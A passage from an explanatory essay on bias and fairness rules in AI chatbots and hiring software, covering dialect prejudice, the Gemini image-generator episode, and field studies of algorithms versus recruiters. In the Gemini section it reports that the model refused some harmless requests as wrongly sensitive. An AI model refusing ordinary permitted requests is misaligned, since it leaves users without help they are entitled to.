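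ChatGPT also uses a standing instruction for profiles that users write of themselves. The model receives the profile with a message saying that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it. For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about half as high when the name came from such a profile as when it came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. The message may be one reason, but the two features differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the message helped.

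OpenAI was testing its own products and used its own model, GPT-4o, as the judge, but it also compared the model's ratings with people's. For gender, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, so the findings on race are much less certain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or slightly better, on a harder version of the test, which OpenAI also ran on GPT-5.6. This version covers only gender and has more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had given biased answers to them. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the model's bias in ordinary use. A newer model could do well partly because the requests target an older model's mistakes and miss the newer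 model's own.

The study used real users' messages, but most of them were unrelated to customer service. It also did not compare a company's service chatbot with the staff who used to answer the same customers, so its results can't be compared with the 12% gap at the airlines.

### Dialect and writing style

A chatbot can give equally good answers to Emily and Lakisha and still serve some users worse, because its answers may also depend on how people write and what they ask about, which differ between groups. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which changes only the name, can't detect this kind of bias. They cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in which GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when an added description of the user said that they had weaker English or less education.

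Hofmann and colleagues studied AI prejudice against African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. Their main result is the title of their paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The training developers use to make models less offensive reduced the prejudice that models expressed openly about Black people, but not their covert prejudice when judging people who used the dialect. So a company that wants to know how its chatbot treats Black customers would have to send it the same complaint in African American English and in Standard American English, and compare the replies.

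Dialect is also harder to hide than a name. Software could rewrite every message in standard English before the model reads it, but this could change what the customer meant. In a school, it would erase part of what the teacher has to assess, since pupils are usually supposed to learn standard written English. A rubric could limit dialect's effect on the grade by marking grammar separately, so that a pupil who writes "he be working" loses marks for grammar but not for the quality of her argument. A service desk has no reason to mark grammar, so giving customers different help because of their dialect is much harder to justify.

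### When a diversity rule misfires

The best-known failure of a fairness rule for generated output involved the image generator that Google added to its chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2024).

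In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, says the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

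The diversity rule's original aim was reasonable. If a user asks for a doctor without describing one, the model has to choose, and always drawing a white man repeats a stereotype. Raghavan says that Gemini should do exactly what the user asks when a request specifies "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog". Requests that imply race without mentioning it are harder. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't specify an ethnicity, but the date and the uniform rule out a random mix. To apply the rule correctly in such cases, the model needs knowledge of history as well as a list of forbidden stereotypes.

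Gemini's pictures of Black Vikings would have passed a test that measured only how varied its pictures were. Similarly, an employer can meet demographic parity without selecting qualified people.

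## Whether rule-bound algorithms discriminate less than people, and how people use their advice

Most tests of fairness rules compare one version of a program with another. To find out whether software discriminates less than human recruiters, both must judge the same applicants. If the software only advises recruiters, the relevant comparison is between their decisions with and without the advice. These comparisons can produce different results. For example, a program with no fairness rule may still be less biased than the recruiters it replaces.

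### Replacing the résumé screener

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one of the few randomised comparisons of software and human screeners, at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of past applications to predict who would get a job offer. Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned each of these 800, with equal odds, to either an automatic interview or the usual review by a human screener. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

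The screeners interviewed about half of the applicants left to them. Automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, adding people the screeners would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. But these extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and they produced more code once hired.

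Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral, but the text of his 2020 draft gives no figures for women or minorities, so the size of their gain is unclear. The model had no fairness formula. Developers generally leave names and demographic details out of such models, but this one could still have used proxies for them, as Amazon's did.

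The model was trained on biased decisions, yet it helped the people those decisions had hurt. Cowgill attributes this to the screeners being inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose graduates of little-known colleges pass the interviews 60% of the time and graduates of famous colleges 20%, but the screeners prefer famous colleges. Given 100 pairs with one graduate of each kind, they interview the little-known college's graduate 30 times, perhaps because of their mood, and the famous college's graduate 70 times. The first group gets 18 offers and the second gets 14. The company's records count anyone without an interview as a failure, so the training data contain 18 successes per 100 applicants from little-known colleges and 14 per 100 from famous ones. The model therefore ranks applicants from little-known colleges higher.

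If the screeners had interviewed the little-known graduate only 20 times, the offers would have been 12 and 16, and the model would have copied their preference. The model reverses the bias only if

q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

where q is how often the screeners pick the candidate they are biased against, p₁ is that candidate's chance of passing, and p₀ is the other candidate's chance. Even when the model does reverse the bias, some of it remains. In the first example, the true chances differ by a factor of three, but the model's estimates are only 18% and 14%. Cowgill also warns that bias by race or gender may be too consistent for a model to learn its way out of it. And if the interviewers mark a group down too, there is a level of bias beyond which no amount of inconsistency among the screeners helps.

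His argument also affects how an auditor should judge a model. A model may give applicants lower scores for inexperience and still get more of the inexperienced ones hired, if the screeners it replaces penalized inexperience even more. An auditor can't learn this from the model's weights, because they contain no information about the screeners.

### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

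A company that screens applicants with a consistent program loses the accidental experiments that Cowgill's model learned from. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a program designed to experiment, called a contextual bandit. It balances choosing the option that looks best now against trying uncertain options to learn about them.

A standard model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of success. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

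score = estimated chance + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose applicant X has an estimated chance of 10%, based on hundreds of similar people, and a bonus of 1 point. Applicant Y has an estimated chance of 9%, based on only a handful, and a bonus of 5 points. The standard model ranks X higher, but the exploring model adds the bonus and ranks Y higher, by 14 to 11. After the interview, the company adds Y's result to the data. If many people like Y do badly, the estimate falls and the bonus shrinks, so the model stops selecting them.

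Li and colleagues tested both models on 88,666 past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters had rejected 95% of the applicants based on their résumés. The table shows whom each method would have selected for an interview. The hiring figures for the two models are estimates, and the last column is a rough calculation from the 13% of all applicants who were Black or Hispanic.

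| Who chose | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired | Black and Hispanic selection rate divided by everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% | 2.1 |

Both models chose more women than the recruiters did and tripled or nearly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire. But the standard model would also have cut the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half.

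The exploring model had no fairness constraint or diversity target. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had less experience with people from their backgrounds. Whether this makes it fairer depends on the definition of fairness. By the rough calculation above, the model would select Black and Hispanic applicants at more than twice the rate of everyone else, so an employer that required demographic parity would have to constrain it. The model also used race and gender as inputs, which is legally risky in the United States. A version without those inputs still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters, though it chose more Asian and fewer white applicants than the original model.

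Li and colleagues also added a fairness rule, a quota for each group, to the standard model. The exploring model selected better candidates than the model with quotas. Of these field studies, this one comes closest to testing software with and without a fairness rule, but its main comparison is between two ways of learning.

The researchers ran both models on old records, so neither model affected who got an interview, and the researchers had to estimate how applicants whom the recruiters had rejected would have done. They did this in several ways, such as using the results of similar people who did get interviews. They also used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting qualities the data missed. A deeper problem is that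 "quality" here mostly means that the company would hire the person, so if its interviewers are biased, the models learn to favor the people those interviewers prefer.

### People and software score the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters scored the recordings, and the AI scored written transcripts on the same criteria. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

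On average, the AI scored women a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men. The recruiters scored women about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than men, though this gap could be due to chance. Shortlists based on the AI's scores would have had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher than the recruiters' shortlists, and a share of under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, over 7 points higher.

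These figures don't show whether the recruiters or the AI was biased. If the women interviewed better, the recruiters underrated them, and if men and women did equally well, the AI overrated the women. Language models sometimes favour women whose résumés are identical to men's, so a shortlist with more women isn't proof of less bias. To test for bias, the researchers would have had to score the same answers with only the speaker's apparent identity changed.

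The researchers compared how well the AI's and the recruiters' scores predicted applicants' careers. A year later, they checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters'. This is some evidence that the AI's scores reflected abilities the recruiters missed, although other employers' biases also affect who gets hired.

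The AI's better predictions seem to come partly from consistency. The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day, and a recruiter who liked an applicant's first answer tended to like the rest. Recruiters also bunched their scores together, which made it harder to tell applicants apart. Some of the AI's advantage may also come from redaction, because it read only transcripts while the recruiters saw applicants' faces and heard their voices. A fair test would give the recruiters transcripts too. The experiment also didn't vary how the vendor had built the tool, so it can't show whether any bias correction by the vendor contributed.

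### When software changes who applies

Telling job applicants that AI will evaluate them can also affect who completes the process. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) invited 726 people who had applied for a web developer job to complete an online interview. They told some that AI would evaluate the answers and others that a hiring team would. Among those told that a hiring team would evaluate them, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview, compared with about 69% of women and 48% of men among those told that AI would.

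The questions were the same, so the effect came from what applicants believed. In a separate survey, women in the technology industry expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI. Women's share of completed applications rose from 22% to 29%, but the sample included so few women that the difference could be due to chance.

The 2026 trial casts doubt on how general this effect is. Some applicants were again told that AI would assess them and others that people would, but women's completion rate relative to men's differed by only about 2 percentage points between the two groups. The margin of error was about 8 points, which rules out anything close to the earlier effect of almost 30. Applicants in the earlier trial typed their answers, while those in the later one had to record themselves speaking and may have disliked this so much that they hardly cared who judged them. Only 40% of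 people invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% did.

Women were also 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although the two groups were equally likely to confirm their interest. So a company could buy a tool that rates women more highly and lose some of the benefit because fewer women complete the interview. An audit of the tool's selection rates would not show this loss, since it covers only people who completed the interview.

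AI can also conduct the interview while people make the hiring decision. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. With AI interviews, 12% more applicants got offers, 18% more started work, and 17% more were still there after a month. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

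Applicants interviewed by AI were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination. That is encouraging, but these reports don't measure how much discrimination occurred, and an overall rise in offers doesn't show that any gap between groups closed. The trial did not test a fairness rule, and offers most likely rose because the AI ran more informative interviews, since the transcripts contained more of what recruiters needed to know.

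*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Gender Equality?* reports a natural experiment in teaching in which AI trainers improved results for both boys and girls and narrowed the gap between them. Recordings of the classes suggest this was partly because the AI trainers used the same emotional tone with boys and girls.

### What people do with a recommendation

Employers usually keep a person in charge. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey which found that only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. (This is not the Wilson who audited pymetrics.) Reviewers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which requires them to disagree with it when it is wrong.

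In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who didn't know the model's choice agreed with it on 60% of the applicants it had approved, excluding those who withdrew. Screeners who knew agreed on 85%, even though nobody had told them how the model worked or how accurate it was. They may have objected less because the company had already decided to interview these people. But adding the screeners' ratings to the model's score didn't improve predictions of who would pass, so deferring to the model was reasonable in this case.

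In the second half of their 2024 study, Avery and colleagues tested whether advice changes bias. They had 507 people from the technology industry, most with hiring experience, rate the web developer applicants out of 100. The raters knew their scores would affect who was hired. Some saw first names, some saw no names, and some saw first names and the AI's score for each applicant.

When raters saw names but no AI score, they gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. When they saw no names, the gap disappeared. When they saw both names and the AI's scores, which were about the same for men and women, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. However, the fall from 2.9 to 1.1 could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most for hiring. At the 90th percentile, after adjusting for applicants' backgrounds, women were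 3 points behind men when raters didn't see the AI's scores and 4.6 points ahead when they did.

The AI probably helped here because its own scores were balanced. The vendor said it had tested the tool for bias and would update it if it found any, but kept the process secret. The experiment therefore shows the effect of balanced scores, but not what made them balanced. It also suggests that an employer might get much the same benefit more cheaply by hiding first names.

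The AI's scores averaged about 31, and raters who saw them lowered their own average from 73 to 56. If people follow a balanced score this closely, they may also follow a biased one.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with simulated AI recommendations. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and asked each to choose three of five candidates to interview, in four rounds of four minutes each. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men with equally good work histories. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate, who was plainly unqualified, had to choose either both white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and both of the others. The table shows how often people chose both white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

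| What the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people showed no significant racial preference. With biased advice, they chose the group it favoured up to about 90% of the time. The moderate levels of bias are more worrying because the rates at which the AI favoured white candidates came from tests of real language models. At those levels, the researchers could not detect a difference between people's choices and the AI's. People followed the AI slightly less closely only when it recommended a single race every time.

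Distrusting the AI gave people limited protection from its influence. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, people who called its recommendations poor still shifted a long way towards those candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The candidates were equally good, so people lost nothing by following the AI, and many may have used it to break a tie. Participants also weren't hiring for a real job. The lack of bias without AI may also be misleading, because the résumés named groups such as a Black student union, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers were studying. Employers in the paired-name experiments, who didn't know they were being studied, did discriminate.

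The study also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test about race and social status before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. The evidence is weak, because although the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. People's scores on the test also didn't predict how they responded to the AI, so if the test helped, it may have done so by reminding people of the subject.

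### Overruling the software for some people and not others

People with experience and opinions of their own overrule software more often, and bias can affect when they do so. Suppose a program recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. A manager then rejects 10% of the recommended applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B. The employer interviews 45 people from A and 35 from B, an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule even though an audit of the program would find no disparity.

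In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied how managers overruled a job test that 15 firms had introduced for low-skilled service work. Applicants answered a questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could still make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner, so most of their exceptions were probably mistakes or favours. But the researchers measured how long employees stayed, so their result doesn't show that the exceptions favoured one race or gender.

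The clearest evidence on race comes from courts. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that racial gaps in bail decisions grew after the change. One reason was that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the new default more often. Another was that the same judge was more likely to overrule the default for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant. A fairness formula inside the risk tool would not have removed either cause, because both involved how judges used the score.

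In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not detectably fall. Judges often overruled the score to be lenient to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts traditionally consider less to blame. This leniency was deliberate, and many people would defend it. Racial gaps grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most, but Avery and colleagues describe the overall evidence on minority defendants as ambiguous.

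These results seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that people copy the AI almost exactly. The results probably differ because Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer one candidate to another, while judges have views about defendants and are held responsible if someone they release commits a crime. An employer can't assume that reviewers will either follow the software or correct it, so it has to record both the recommendation and the final decision and compare overrides by group.

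A fairness rule can also have no effect when the manager is unbiased. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, modelled a program that screens equally qualified men and women under a fairness constraint, and whose shortlist goes to an unbiased manager. Suppose the program would shortlist 15 men and 5 women without the rule, but 10 of each with it, and the manager hires five people. If he uses the same criteria as the program, the women added by the rule will rank below the top men, and he may hire the same five people as before. If he looks for something the program doesn't measure, about half of his hires will be women, compared with a quarter without the rule.

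### Showing people their own decisions

Software can also show people how they have been deciding and leave the next decision to them. A recruiter might learn, for example, that she invited 40% of the men she considered last year to interview and 28% of the women. Because the software makes no recommendation, she can't defer to a biased one. This approach works only if people recognise the bias as their own and act differently.

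People are usually bad at recognizing their own biases, even when they see bias in others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could help people overcome it. In some of the experiments, participants rated things like rental listings, where the host's name or photograph could suggest race. The researchers then showed them a set of ratings and asked how much race or another irrelevant trait had influenced those ratings. They told some participants that the ratings were their own, and others that the ratings came from an algorithm trained on their own.

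People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the ratings were identical and the researchers paid them to answer honestly. This difference was largest among people with a strong bias blind spot, and it appeared for irrelevant traits such as race but not for relevant information such as customer reviews. People saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another person's. They were also more likely to correct ratings for bias when they believed an algorithm had produced them.

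This result is promising because an employer could train a model on a recruiter's past choices just to show her the pattern, without using it to select anyone. But correcting ratings in an experiment is easier than deciding differently about the next applicant, and the experiments did not follow people into their later work.

Two studies that measured later behaviour suggest that awareness can reduce bias, although neither used AI. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) followed up an earlier finding that professional basketball referees in the United States favoured players of their own race when calling fouls. The bias disappeared after the finding received wide press coverage in 2007. There was no comparison group of referees who had missed the news, so something else may have contributed.

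In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina and colleagues ran a randomised test with Italian teachers. The teachers had been giving immigrant pupils lower marks than native pupils who did equally well on anonymously marked tests. Each teacher took an implicit association test about immigrants, and the researchers told some of them their result before they decided the term's marks and others afterwards. Teachers told beforehand gave immigrant pupils higher marks than those told afterwards. But this was also true of teachers who had not been marking immigrants down, so some of them may have overcorrected. A teacher could at least see from a summary of her actual marks whether she had anything to correct.

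An employer could test such a summary by giving it to some managers and not to others, then comparing whom they hire. Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard used a similar design in *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?*, with more than 125 managers and 5,000 applicants at a Fortune 100 company. They gave managers information in three forms to see how each affected racial and gender gaps in hiring and promotion. A company could add AI to this design by giving one group of managers a plain table of their past choices and another group the choices of a model trained on those past choices. If Celiktutan and colleagues are right, the second group should find it easier to admit there is a pattern, and the company could check its hiring records to see whether they acted on it.
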